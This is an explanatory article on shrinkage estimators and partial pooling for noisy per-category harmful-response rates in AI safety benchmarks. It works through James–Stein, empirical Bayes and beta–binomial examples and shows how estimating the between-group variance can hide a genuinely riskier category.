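# Shrinkage estimators and the detection of small effects in AI safety evaluations

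## Why safety metrics are noisy, and what shrinkage does about it

A shrinkage estimator estimates several quantities at once. It starts with a separate noisy measurement of each quantity and moves every measurement part of the way toward a common value, usually the average of them all. The resulting estimates are, on average, closer to the truth than the original measurements, but they are also biased. If a quantity is far from the common value, its estimate ends up too close to that value.

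Researchers who test AI systems for safety face this trade-off whenever they split a result into parts. In a typical test, they send a language model requests for harmful help, and a second language model, the judge, labels each response harmful or not harmful. The harmful-response rate is the share of prompts that get a response judged harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, calls it the headline safety metric. An evaluator can compute one rate per harm category (cybercrime, harassment and so on) for a single model, or one overall rate for each of several models. A group is any unit with its own estimate, such as a category, model, task or subgroup.

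Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 79% rely on pass/fail proportions as their main or only metric, typically without confidence intervals. Without those intervals, a reader who sees that a model scores 4% in one category and 1% in another cannot tell whether the gap would appear again in a second run with fresh prompts.

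### How few trials stand behind a rate

HarmBench is a widely used set of harmful requests. *HarmBench* (2024) describes 510 behaviours in seven categories, 110 of them involving images. Zhang ran the 400 text behaviours on six models. That set has 100 prompts on copyright but only 25 on harassment and 22 on general harm. Other test sets have fewer prompts per category on average. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts for 44 risk categories, an average of ten each, and that BeaverTails-Eval has 700 for 14. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, uses 200 harmful prompts in 14 hazard categories, half of which contain exactly ten prompts.

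Tests of agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, have even fewer tasks in the categories that matter. The safety suite in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, has 311 tasks, of which 57 are benign and the rest fall into three attack types with 194, 40 and 20 tasks. One reason is cost. A single task in some agent benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, according to *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. *Workerville* (2026), a benchmark that places agents in a simulated workplace, ran only one episode for each combination of model, task and configuration because of computing costs. Group sizes can also be uneven by design. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, kept more tasks for pairings of harm and attack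 strategy that produced realistic, stable scenarios, and fewer for pairings that produced brittle ones.

Low event rates make the noise worse, because a rate near zero rests on a handful of harmful responses even when the evaluator sends many prompts. MiniMax M2, one of Zhang's six models, had a rate of 0.5% under five of the twelve judge wordings tried, or about two harmful responses in the whole set. If two harmful responses are split among seven categories, at least five categories have none.

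### The standard error of a rate

A group's raw estimate is the average computed from its own data alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of prompts that the evaluator could have written. On that view, another draw would give a different raw estimate. The sampling variance is the variance of the raw estimate over repeated tests with new prompts and new responses, and its square root is the standard error. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

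For a category with 100 prompts and a harmful-response rate of 2%, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the rate itself. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts, so reaching 0.7 points in each of twenty categories would take 8,000 prompts. The table applies the formula to the category sizes in Zhang's test. The mean rates are averages over six models and twelve judge wordings. The last column assumes a single model with a true rate of 2% in every category.

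| Category | Prompts | Mean harmful-response rate | Standard error at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 1.4 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 1.7 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 1.7 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 1.7 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 1.9 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 2.8 points |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 3.0 points |

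A small effect here means a true difference about as large as the standard error or smaller. A rise in harmful responses from 2% to 3% in a category of 100 prompts is small by this definition, although it is a 50% increase and could matter a great deal over millions of conversations. The same rise measured on 10,000 prompts would be a large effect because the standard error would be much smaller.

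The formula tends to understate uncertainty. Miller points out that related prompts carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, a standard error that allowed for this was three times the naive one. Safety prompts written as variations on one template would raise the same problem. The formula is also unreliable when the true rate is near zero. A category with a true rate of 2% has a 13% chance of producing no harmful responses in 100 prompts, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero even though the rate is still uncertain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates to measure the coverage of the usual 95% interval, meaning how often it contained the true rate. With 100 questions, coverage was 92.5%. They recommend alternatives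 such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 3.7% when none of 100 responses is harmful.

Some noise does not come from sampling. Zhang gave the same judge model twelve differently worded instructions with the same definition of harm, and the measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. For GPT-4.1, whose rate was close to 4%, the range was 2.1 points, about twice the standard error on 400 prompts. Adding prompts does not reduce this error. Shrinkage does not correct it either, because the usual calculation of how far to shrink accounts only for sampling variance.

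### Why the highest raw rate is usually too high

Suppose a model has a true harmful-response rate of exactly 2% in each of twenty categories, and an evaluator tests each category with 100 prompts. The chance that the highest raw rate is 4% or more is about 95%, and on average the highest is near 5%, two and a half times the true rate. Some category will very probably show 0%. An evaluator who investigates the category with the highest rate is therefore following up a difference that is due only to chance.

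Each raw rate is a true rate plus an error, so a category can rank highest because its true rate is high, because its error is positive, or both. Even when the true rates differ, the highest raw rate is therefore more likely to include a positive error than a negative one. When the evaluator tests that category again with new prompts, the true rate is the same but the error is new, so the second result tends to be lower, an effect called regression to the mean.

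People who monitor accidents have dealt with noisy rates for decades. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026), an aviation safety study, recounts two earlier findings on rare events across many sites. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter showed that sampling error dominates league tables of institutions when the counts are small. In road safety, analysts combine the count at each site with a prediction from a model of similar sites, which pulls the estimate toward the group mean and removes regression-to-the-mean bias from before-and-after comparisons. A table of harm categories with 20 to 100 prompts each has the same statistical structure as a table of road junctions with a few crashes each.

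### Pooling

The scatter in a table of raw rates comes from sampling variance and from between-group variance, which measures how much the true values differ from group to group. In the example with twenty equal categories, the between-group variance is zero, so all of the scatter is noise. In Zhang's data it is plainly above zero, because the gap between copyright and harassment is far too wide to be due to chance.

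If the between-group variance really were zero, it would be best to pool all the prompts and give every group the same estimate, which is called complete pooling. Twenty categories of 100 prompts make 2,000, and the standard error of a 2% rate falls from 1.4 points to 0.3. But where categories differ, complete pooling estimates the overall average precisely and misses the differences, so a model that fails badly on cybercrime alone gets the same figure for cybercrime as for everything else. Keeping the raw estimates avoids this problem but leaves each category's standard error as large as it was before pooling.

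Partial pooling estimates each group's value as a weighted average of its raw estimate and the common centre. The shrinkage weight is the share given to the raw estimate, so a weight of one leaves that estimate unchanged and a weight of zero is complete pooling. With a weight of 0.4, a category with a raw rate of 5% in a table centred on 2% has a shrunken estimate of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 2% = 3.2%. The weight rises with the between-group variance and falls with the group's sampling variance, so a category with 22 prompts is pulled more strongly toward the centre than one with 100. *PEBS* (2026) applies partial pooling to the people whose ratings train a reward model, a program that scores a language model's responses. Complete pooling would ignore who gave each rating, but partial pooling fits each rater separately and then pulls the fit toward the pooled one, most strongly for raters with few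 ratings.

### Stein's result

In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that, when estimating three or more means, some estimation rule has a lower expected total squared error than the groups' own averages, whatever the true means are. No such rule exists for one or two means. The result assumes that each measurement has a normally distributed error of known variance. It is surprising because, without outside knowledge, a group's own average seems the obvious best estimate of its mean.

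Willard James and Stein published a simple version in 1961. The James–Stein estimator moves all the raw estimates toward a chosen point by the same proportion, which is smaller the farther the estimates lie from that point relative to their noise. A badly chosen point therefore does little harm, but it also brings little gain. The result holds even for unrelated quantities, such as a wheat harvest, the attendance at a tennis tournament and the weight of a chocolate bar. Harmful-response rates meet its conditions only roughly, because an estimate of a 2% rate from 22 prompts is far from normally distributed and its variance is unknown.

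The guarantee applies only to the total error, so the error for a single group can rise. Suppose nineteen categories have a true rate of 2% and one has a true rate of 8%, with 100 prompts each, and the evaluator moves every raw rate halfway to 2%. (The James–Stein rule would set the proportion from the data, but a fixed half simplifies the arithmetic.) The expected squared error, summed over all twenty categories, falls from 44.6 to 20.2 squared percentage points. For the 8% category, however, it rises from 7.4 to 10.8, which leaves an evaluator who is looking for the dangerous category worse off than before.

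Most analysts now shrink estimates with Bayesian methods, which use a probability distribution, called the prior, to describe how true values vary across groups. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the groups' own data, usually its centre and variance, and then treats it as known. The James–Stein estimator is a special case. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the group values and the prior together, and its final intervals reflect the uncertainty about both. The two approaches usually give similar answers when there are hundreds of groups. But seven groups, as in HarmBench, are too few to estimate precisely how much the true rates differ. Empirical Bayes still uses a single estimate of the between-group variance, so its intervals can be too narrow, while a hierarchical model averages over the plausible values.

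Neither approach changes which estimates have low squared error. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), a paper in statistical theory, shows that replacing a single group's raw estimate with the common centre lowers its expected squared error exactly when the true difference between the group and the centre is smaller than the standard error. Small effects fall in this range. If a category has a true rate of 3%, the centre is 2%, and there are 100 prompts, then 2% has a lower expected squared error than the estimate from the category's own data. But reporting 2% hides the category's real difference from the centre.

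## How the amount of shrinkage is computed

An evaluator computes the shrinkage weight from the sampling variance and the between-group variance. The sampling variance follows from the number of prompts and the rate. The between-group variance is harder to estimate because nobody observes the true rates. When the differences between groups are small, the usual estimate is often zero.

### The weight on a group's own data

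Let θ be a group's true rate, y its raw estimate and μ the common centre. Write σ² for the sampling variance and τ² for the between-group variance. The shrunken estimate is wy + (1 − w)μ, where w is the shrinkage weight, and its error is

w(y − θ) + (1 − w)(μ − θ).

The term with y − θ is the noise that remains from the raw estimate, and the term with μ − θ is the bias from moving toward the centre. The noise averages zero whatever the true rate is, so the expected squared error, averaged over the groups, is w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ². A larger weight lets in more noise and a smaller one adds more bias. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσ² = (1 − w)τ², and therefore

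w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The variance of the raw estimates across groups is τ² + σ², where τ² is the variance of the true rates and σ² is the variance of the noise. The weight on each group's own data is τ²/(τ² + σ²), the share of the total variance that comes from real differences. If τ² and σ² are equal, each group's own data gets half the weight.

Morris and Tang (2011) derive the same weight from the normal–normal model in *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization*. In that model, the true values are normally distributed with mean μ and variance τ², and each raw estimate is normally distributed around its true value with variance σ². Bayes' theorem then gives each true value a normal posterior distribution centred on the weighted average, with variance wσ². The derivation above does not assume normal distributions, but it considers only weighted averages. If the normal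 model is correct, no other kind of rule does better than this weighted average.

The weight goes to zero as τ² goes to zero, which gives complete pooling, and to one as τ² grows without bound, which gives separate raw estimates. *Income, education, and other poverty-related variables* (2023) points out these two limits in an analysis of poverty data.

### Twenty harm categories

Suppose an evaluator tests a model in 20 harm categories with 100 prompts each. The true harmful-response rate is 2% in 19 categories and 6% in the other, so the mean is 2.2%. Nineteen categories are 0.2 points below the mean and one is 3.8 points above it, so the between-group variance is (19 × 0.2² + 3.8²)/20 = 0.76 squared percentage points. The sampling variance at a rate of 2.2% is 2.2 × 97.8/100 = 2.15. The weight is 0.76/(0.76 + 2.15) = 0.26.

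If the 6% category produces six harmful responses, its shrunken estimate is 0.26 × 6% + 0.74 × 2.2% = 3.2%. The raw estimate was correct in this case, and shrinkage moved it about three quarters of the way to the centre. A category with no harmful responses moves up to 1.6%. The table shows how shrinkage weakens as the evaluator adds prompts.

| Prompts per category | Sampling variance | Weight on own data | A raw 6% becomes | A raw 0% becomes |
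|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 0.26 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 400 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 5.2% | 0.5% |

Even with 1,000 prompts per category, or 20,000 in all, the estimate is still 0.8 points too low. (Whether an estimate of 3.2% should trigger an investigation is a separate decision.)

One category accounts for 95% of the between-group variance here. If its true rate were also 2%, τ² would be zero, and so would the correct weight. So almost all the evidence that the categories differ has to come from this category, which has only 100 prompts and is the one the evaluator most needs to measure.

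### The version for counts

The normal distribution describes small counts badly, so the beta–binomial model works with the counts directly. It treats the number of harmful responses in a category as binomial, so each prompt in the category has the same chance of producing one. The prior for the true rates is a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b).

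After x harmful responses in n prompts, Bayes' theorem gives the category's true rate another beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x. Its mean is the shrunken estimate:

(x + a) / (n + a + b).

The parameters *a* and *b* act like the results of an imaginary earlier test with *a* harmful responses and *b* harmless ones. The weight on the category's own data is *n*/(*n* + *a* + *b*).

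The evaluator chooses a and b for the example so that the beta distribution's mean and variance match the overall mean and the between-group variance. A beta distribution with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). With m = 0.022 and a variance of 0.000076 (0.76 squared percentage points, written as a proportion), a + b is about 282 and a is about 6.2. The prior therefore has nearly three times the weight of the category's own 100 prompts. Six harmful responses give an estimate of (6 + 6.2)/(100 + 282) = 3.2%, and zero give 6.2/382 = 1.6%, the same as before.

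The formula pools information only if a and b are set using data from the other groups. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which forecasts how often a model will misbehave after release, fixes both at 0.5, a choice known as the Jeffreys prior. The estimated rate is then 0.5% for zero events in 100 trials and 6.4% for six. This prior has the weight of a single trial and is centred on 50%. It keeps a forecast from being exactly zero, but it uses no data from the other categories of misbehaviour.

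A strong prior can determine the result by itself. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives an example with two models and three question-answering tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both models answered half the questions correctly on every task, except that model B scored 57.5% on the smallest, where its true accuracy was 52.5%. A bootstrap interval for the difference in mean accuracy, from resampling the questions, ran from 5.9 points in B's favour to 1.0 in A's. With a prior worth about 4,000 questions per task, the interval ran from 2.1 to 0.3 points in B's favour, correctly indicating that B was the better model.

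But the prior for B was centred on 52.5% and the prior for A on 50%, so the priors favoured B before any questions were scored. If both priors had been centred on 50%, B's estimate on the small task would have been (115 + 2,000)/4,200 = 50.4%. Its lead in mean accuracy would have shrunk to about 0.1 points, and the same 4,000 prior questions would have hidden a real difference.

### The James–Stein formula

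The James–Stein estimator computes the weight from the data without a separate estimate of τ². For k groups with the same sampling variance and a centre fixed in advance, let S be the sum of the squared distances (y − μ)² divided by σ². The weight is

w = 1 − (k − 2)/S.

If every true value equals the centre, S averages k and the weight is usually near zero. Real differences between groups raise both S and the weight. Subtracting 2 from k corrects a bias. In the normal–normal model, S equals a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom (a sum of k squared standard normal variables) divided by 1 − w. The reciprocal of that chi-squared variable averages 1/(k − 2), so (k − 2)/S averages 1 − w. If the centre is the average of the groups, k − 3 replaces k − 2.

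*Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) applies the formula to ten New York hospitals that performed heart bypass surgery in 1992. Each hospital has a quality index in units of its standard error, with the state average at zero. The indices range from −2.15 to 2.05. S is 11.62, so the weight is 1 − 8/11.62 = 0.31, which moves the best hospital from 2.05 to 0.64 and the worst from −2.15 to −0.67. The estimated total squared error falls from 10 to 4.5.

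With an S of 11.62, a test of whether all ten hospitals are equal would not reject equality even at the 30% level. Yet Morris and Lysy note that most of the medical community would not believe the hospitals are equal. The James–Stein weight of 0.31 keeps part of the differences between hospitals, whereas an evaluator who pooled everything after a non-significant test would keep none.

When S is smaller than k − 2, the formula gives a negative weight, which would push each group's estimate past the centre. Setting a negative weight to zero lowers the total error further, and statisticians nearly always do this.

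The formula also requires equal sampling variances, which are rare in practice. In the full set of 31 hospitals, the sampling variances differ by a factor of more than 20. Morris and Lysy show that a rule can still keep Stein's guarantee when variances are this unequal, but only by shrinking the noisy groups less than the precise ones. One such rule in their comparison moves a hospital with 67 patients only 8% of the way to the centre and one with 274 patients 33% of the way. Weighting each hospital's own data by τ²/(τ² + σ²), computed separately for each hospital, sensibly shrinks the noisy groups more. With their preferred estimate of τ², the smaller hospital's own data gets a weight of 0.07 and the larger one's 0.23. Harm categories with 22 and 100 prompts need separate weights for the same reason, and computing these weights requires an estimate of τ².

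### Estimating the between-group variance

The simplest way to estimate τ² is the method of moments. The raw rates vary across groups with variance τ² + σ², so an evaluator can compute their variance and subtract the sampling variance, σ². Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* to estimate language-model accuracy on subgroups of questions. They shrink each subgroup's rate toward its own regression prediction instead of a common average, so they average the squared distances from those predictions and subtract the sampling variances. If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

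A second method maximises the marginal likelihood, which means choosing the τ² that makes the observed raw rates most probable after averaging over the unknown true rates. When all groups are the same size, this method does almost the same subtraction. It returns zero when the subtraction would be negative.

Neither method is precise with few groups. In the 20-category example, the moment estimate of τ² has a standard error of about (τ² + σ²)√(2/k) = 2.91 × 0.32 = 0.92 squared points, which is larger than τ² itself (0.76). Even an estimate of τ² that is correct on average produces too much shrinkage on average, as Morris and Tang show. The pull toward the centre, σ²/(σ² + τ²), rises more when τ² is underestimated than it falls when τ² is overestimated by the same amount.

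The third method is the hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the analyst puts a prior on τ² and averages the weight over the plausible values of τ². For the ten hospitals, maximum likelihood gives a weight of 0.14, which shrinks the best hospital's index from 2.05 to 0.29. James–Stein gives a weight of 0.31 and an index of 0.64. Morris and Lysy's flat prior, which treats every non-negative τ² as equally likely in advance, gives a weight of 0.43 and an index of 0.88. All three methods use the same data, so the threefold difference comes entirely from how they treat τ².

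### When the estimate is zero

Suppose one run of the 20-category test gives these counts of harmful responses per 100 prompts: two categories with 0, four with 1, seven with 2, four with 3, two with 4, and the dangerous category with 6. The mean is 2.2%. The variance of the raw rates is 2.06 squared percentage points and the sampling variance is 2.15, so the moment estimate of τ² is −0.09, which the evaluator sets to zero. The weight is then also zero, so all 20 categories get an estimate of 2.2%, including the dangerous one, whose true rate is 6%.

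The counts in this run are not unusual. By chance, the 19 ordinary categories varied a little less than expected, which offset the contribution of the dangerous one. When the centre is known and the sampling variances are equal, Morris and Tang give the probability of a negative moment estimate as the chance that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom falls below k(1 − w). The formula relies on a normal approximation to the counts. In the example, k(1 − w) is 20 × 0.74 = 14.8 and the probability is about 21%, so shrinkage removes every difference between the categories in roughly a fifth of repetitions. With 400 prompts per category, the probability is about 1%. With 100 prompts per category but only seven categories, and the same variances, it is more than a third.

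Small differences between categories are more likely than large ones to produce a negative moment estimate of τ². According to Morris and Tang, the estimate is negative more often than not if τ² is below 2σ²/(3k). For 20 categories with 100 prompts each, this threshold corresponds to a harmful response rate of about 3.2% in one category and 2% in the other nineteen. In most runs of that test, the evaluator would get the same estimate for every category, even though one produces harmful responses 60% more often than the rest.

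The beta–binomial version can fail in the same way. If the counts vary no more than expected from binomial noise, the likelihood keeps rising as a + b grows. The imaginary earlier test then becomes infinitely large, and the category's own 100 prompts have no effect on its estimate.

A zero estimate of τ² also produces false precision. The normal–normal model gives each shrunken estimate a variance of wσ², which is zero when w is zero, so every category gets an estimate of 2.2% with no uncertainty. *Analysis of variance*, a paper on hierarchical models, warns against setting a variance to zero for this reason. In Morris and Tang's simulations, 95% intervals based on the maximum-likelihood estimate contained the true value less than half the time as τ² approached zero, and adding groups did not fix this.

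Zero estimates of τ² also occur in official statistics. Lahiri and Pramanik (2011), in *Discussion of "Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization"*, examine US estimates of child poverty for the fifty states and the District of Columbia, which combine a survey with predictions from tax, food-stamp and census records. A standard likelihood method gave a positive τ² for 1993 and zero for 1997. With τ² at zero, every state's estimate would have equalled its prediction, and its own 1997 survey result would have affected the estimate only through the regression used to make the predictions. Averaging over a flat prior gave California's own survey data a weight of 0.32 in 1997 and Mississippi's noisier data a weight of 0.08. The 1997 estimate of τ² was probably zero by chance, since the states are unlikely to have stopped differing from their predictions between 1993 and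 1997.

### A prior on the between-group variance

A prior prevents the collapse because it gives τ² a range of plausible values. In the run above, the data are compatible with a τ² of zero, but also with 0.5 or 1. A hierarchical model averages the weight over the plausible values, and this average is positive because the weight is positive for every τ² above zero.

Some shortcuts need no averaging. Morris and Tang multiply the likelihood by τ² and then maximize the product. The product is zero at τ² = 0, so the estimate of τ² must be above zero. *A Hierarchical Model for the Ages of Galactic Halo White Dwarfs* (2017), an astronomy paper with the same problem, multiplies by τ instead, which is a weaker correction. The next table applies each method to the run in which the dangerous category had 6 harmful responses and the moment estimate was negative.

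| Method | Weight on own data | A raw 6% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Moments or marginal likelihood | 0 | 2.2% |
| James–Stein | 0.07 | 2.5% |
| Likelihood multiplied by τ | 0.21 | 3.0% |
| Average over a flat prior on τ² | 0.27 | 3.2% |
| Likelihood multiplied by τ² | 0.31 | 3.4% |
| True τ² known | 0.26 | 3.2% |

The flat prior comes close to the true weight partly by luck, because another run would give a different S. All three corrections still leave a visible difference between the dangerous category and the others.

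However, the same corrections also keep differences that are only noise. Suppose all 20 categories have a true rate of 2%, so that the correct weight on each category's own data is zero. In a typical run, the flat prior would still give a weight of about 0.28, and a category that reached 5% by chance would get an estimate of 2.8%. When the centre is estimated from the data, Morris and Tang's shortcut always gives a group's own data at least 2/(k − 1) of the weight. That minimum is 11% with 20 categories but a third with seven, however closely the seven raw rates agree. The intervals met their 95% coverage target in the simulations, but when the groups barely differed, coverage was well above 95%, so the intervals were wider than necessary.

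Lahiri and Pramanik vary the strength of the correction by multiplying the likelihood by τ² raised to a power q, where q = 0 means no correction and q = 1 is Morris and Tang's choice. To a good approximation, the bias in the estimated pull disappears when q equals the true weight. That would be 0.26 in the 20-category example, but in practice the evaluator doesn't know the true weight and is using the method to estimate it. They suggest q = 0.5 as a compromise, and in their simulations it usually had less bias than q = 1.

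Some priors make the collapse worse. *Income, education, and other poverty-related variables* shows that the likelihood levels off at a positive value as τ approaches zero, so the amount of probability near zero depends only on the prior. A prior proportional to 1/τ² forces complete pooling whatever the data are. Morris and Lysy report that researchers sometimes make the mistake of using this prior, which looks neutral and has an equivalent form that analysts use for other variances. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) reports that an inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 0.01, which also has a reputation for being harmless, heavily favours very small variances.

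Statisticians who combine clinical trials have the most experience with this choice, because they often have only a few trials of a treatment. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) recommends a prior that puts most of its probability on small to large differences between trials and perhaps 5% on very large ones. A half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, can do this. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) studies examples with two to five trials and notes that results depend more on the prior when there are fewer trials, and that statisticians have not agreed on a general way to set such priors. An evaluator with seven harm categories has only slightly more information about τ² than these statisticians do.

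### Errors in the sampling variance

So far the sampling variance σ² has been treated as known, but an evaluator can get it wrong. An error in σ² affects the weight in two ways, because σ² appears in the weight formula and is also subtracted to get τ².

Suppose the prompts in each category are variations on a few templates and the true sampling variance is 4.3 squared points, twice the 2.15 given by the usual formula. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, models such related prompts as clusters. The variance of the raw rates is then about 0.76 + 4.3 = 5.06. An evaluator who subtracts only 2.15 gets a τ² of 2.91, almost four times the true value, because they have counted the unrecognised noise as real differences between categories. The weight is then 2.91/5.06 = 0.58 instead of 0.15. A raw rate of 6% becomes 4.4% instead of 2.8%, even if the category reached 6%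 by luck.

Overstating the sampling variance has the opposite effect. In the original example, the raw rates have a variance of about 2.91 squared points. If the evaluator overstates the sampling variance by 35% or more, it reaches or exceeds that figure, so the expected moment estimate is zero or negative and the differences between the estimates usually vanish. A cautious evaluator might use the largest possible sampling variance for 100 prompts, which is 25 squared points and occurs at a rate of 50%. This would virtually guarantee complete pooling.

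When rates are low, computing σ² separately from each category's own raw rate causes a further problem. A category with no harmful responses gets a sampling variance of zero and so a weight of one, which leaves its estimate at 0%. A category with six gets a variance of 6 × 94/100 = 5.64. If τ² is 0.76, its weight is 0.12 and its estimate falls to 2.7%. The method therefore leaves the reassuring results unchanged and shrinks the alarming one most. Using the overall rate of 2.2% to compute σ² for every category avoids this, as does the beta–binomial formula. Morris and Lysy use a third solution for the hospitals' death rates, transforming each rate with an arcsine function so that its sampling variance depends almost entirely on the number of patients.

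## What shrinkage gains on average in model evaluation

The right shrinkage weight lowers the average error, but an evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same noisy data. Researchers can test whether shrinkage still helps by using large benchmarks, which have enough data to approximate each group's true rate. They treat the rate computed from all of a group's data as the true rate, then draw a small sample and measure the errors of its raw and shrunken estimates.

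This practice developed in 2024, on models that newer ones have since replaced, and most of the tests measure accuracy rather than harmful responses. The results are still relevant to safety metrics because, for any metric, the shrinkage weight depends on how noisy the groups are and how much they differ.

### Small samples from large benchmarks

Fogliato and colleagues ran four small language models, including Gemma-2b and Mistral-7B, on a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks. The questions were divided into groups by topic or task, from 40 groups in one benchmark to more than 200 in another. The researchers sampled questions in proportion to group size, with about ten in the smallest groups, and repeated this 1,000 times. They compared three estimates of accuracy on each group: the raw estimate, a regression prediction, and an empirical Bayes estimate that moves the raw estimate toward the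 prediction. The regression used the text of the questions, the model's confidence, and labels for the model and task.

On average, the empirical Bayes estimates had 30% lower squared error than the raw estimates and 20% lower than the regression. The squared error of a raw estimate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so a 30% reduction has the same effect as adding about 43% more prompts. For a harm category with 100 prompts and a rate of 2%, the same reduction would lower the typical error from 1.4 percentage points to about 1.2. This helps when prompts are expensive, but a rise from 2% to 3% would still be smaller than the typical error.

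In a second experiment, every group had the same number of questions. The table gives squared errors relative to the raw estimates, as medians across benchmarks.

| Questions per group | Regression | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

With 50 questions per group, the regression did much worse than the raw estimates, because more data reduces the noise in the raw estimates but does not remove the regression's bias. Moving the raw estimates part of the way toward the regression's predictions still helped, because poor predictions get little weight.

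Raw estimates were the most accurate on BIG-bench tasks that require an exact text answer. Their mean squared error (in thousandths) was 1.0, against 1.6 for empirical Bayes and 19.5 for the regression, or typical errors of 3.2, 4.0 and 14 percentage points. With σ² = 1.0 and τ² = 19.5, the weight formula gives a weight of 0.95 and predicts an error of 0.95 for empirical Bayes, slightly lower than for the raw estimates. The extra error probably came from estimating the variances, or from using one τ² for groups that differed greatly in how well the regression fitted them. On the other two text-generation benchmarks, empirical Bayes had 21% and 55% lower error than the raw estimates.

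The number of groups also matters. Two further datasets, one on criminal reoffending and one on school mathematics results, had fewer than ten groups each. On both, the regression alone beat empirical Bayes, possibly because the between-group variance was hard to estimate from so few groups. Both methods still beat the raw estimates.

The 95% intervals around the empirical Bayes estimates were on average 20% narrower than those around the raw estimates, and in most benchmarks they contained the true value at least 90% of the time. However, a standard interval should contain the true value for each group 95% of the time, whereas the empirical Bayes intervals reach 95% only on average across groups. With 20 groups, intervals that always contain the true value in 19 and never in the other would meet that average. Fogliato and colleagues warn that testing hypotheses about groups with these intervals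 can lead to unsupported conclusions.

### Demographic subgroups

Fairness researchers have the same problem with small groups when they report a system's performance by race, sex and age, a practice called disaggregated evaluation. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days, in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). They treated the model's performance on 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions. Four racial categories, four age bands and two genders gave 32 groups. Nearly half of these had fewer than 25 records in a sample, and Hispanic women aged 80 or over had six.

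The researchers compared raw estimates with James–Stein, empirical Bayes and their own structured regression, which has a separate term for every group and penalizes large terms. With no penalty it returns the raw estimates, and with a heavy one it gives every group the same value. All three shrinkage methods had clearly lower mean absolute error (the average distance from the truth) than the raw estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The differences among the three were small, though structured regression tended to do best on small groups. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, with coverage close to the target. An earlier Bayesian method had the narrowest intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

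*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) makes use of the overlap between demographic groups. It models each group's value as the sum of an overall level, an effect for each attribute, effects for combinations of attributes, and a term for the group itself. The estimate for a small group of older women can then use data from other women and other older people. The method sets the size of each effect by minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates a rule's total squared error without the true values. SureMap weights each group's squared error by the group's number of records, so it aims to reduce the weighted total rather than the error for any particular group.

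SureMap beat the other methods on the diabetes data and on a test in which Llama 3 70B predicted people's incomes from census records. Its gains were again largest in small groups. In a speech-recognition test, it did about as well as a James–Stein rule, and complete pooling was best when data were extremely scarce.

Khodak and colleagues also trained an income classifier on Californian data and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories. A version of SureMap that shared information among them roughly halved the error of the raw estimates in a typical state, using a tenth of the data, but the estimates for two of the 50 got worse. A James–Stein rule that shared information in a similar way improved the estimates for all 50, though its typical gain was smaller. An evaluator might prefer the James–Stein rule if a worse estimate for one state would cause serious problems. Each state's error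 is an average over demographic groups, so some groups' estimates may have got worse even in the 48 states that SureMap improved.

Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases the results toward "less disparity" and can make a system look fairer than it is, and they recommend examining confidence intervals as well as the estimates. The weight w determines the size of this bias. Raw estimates have variance τ² + σ² across groups, and shrinkage multiplies their distances from the centre by w, so the shrunken estimates have variance w²(τ² + σ²) = wτ². In the earlier example of 20 harm categories, w is 0.26 and the standard deviation of the shrunken rates is about half that of the true rates. A reader who took the table of shrunken rates at face value would underestimate how much the categories differ.

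### Benchmark averages and repeated trials

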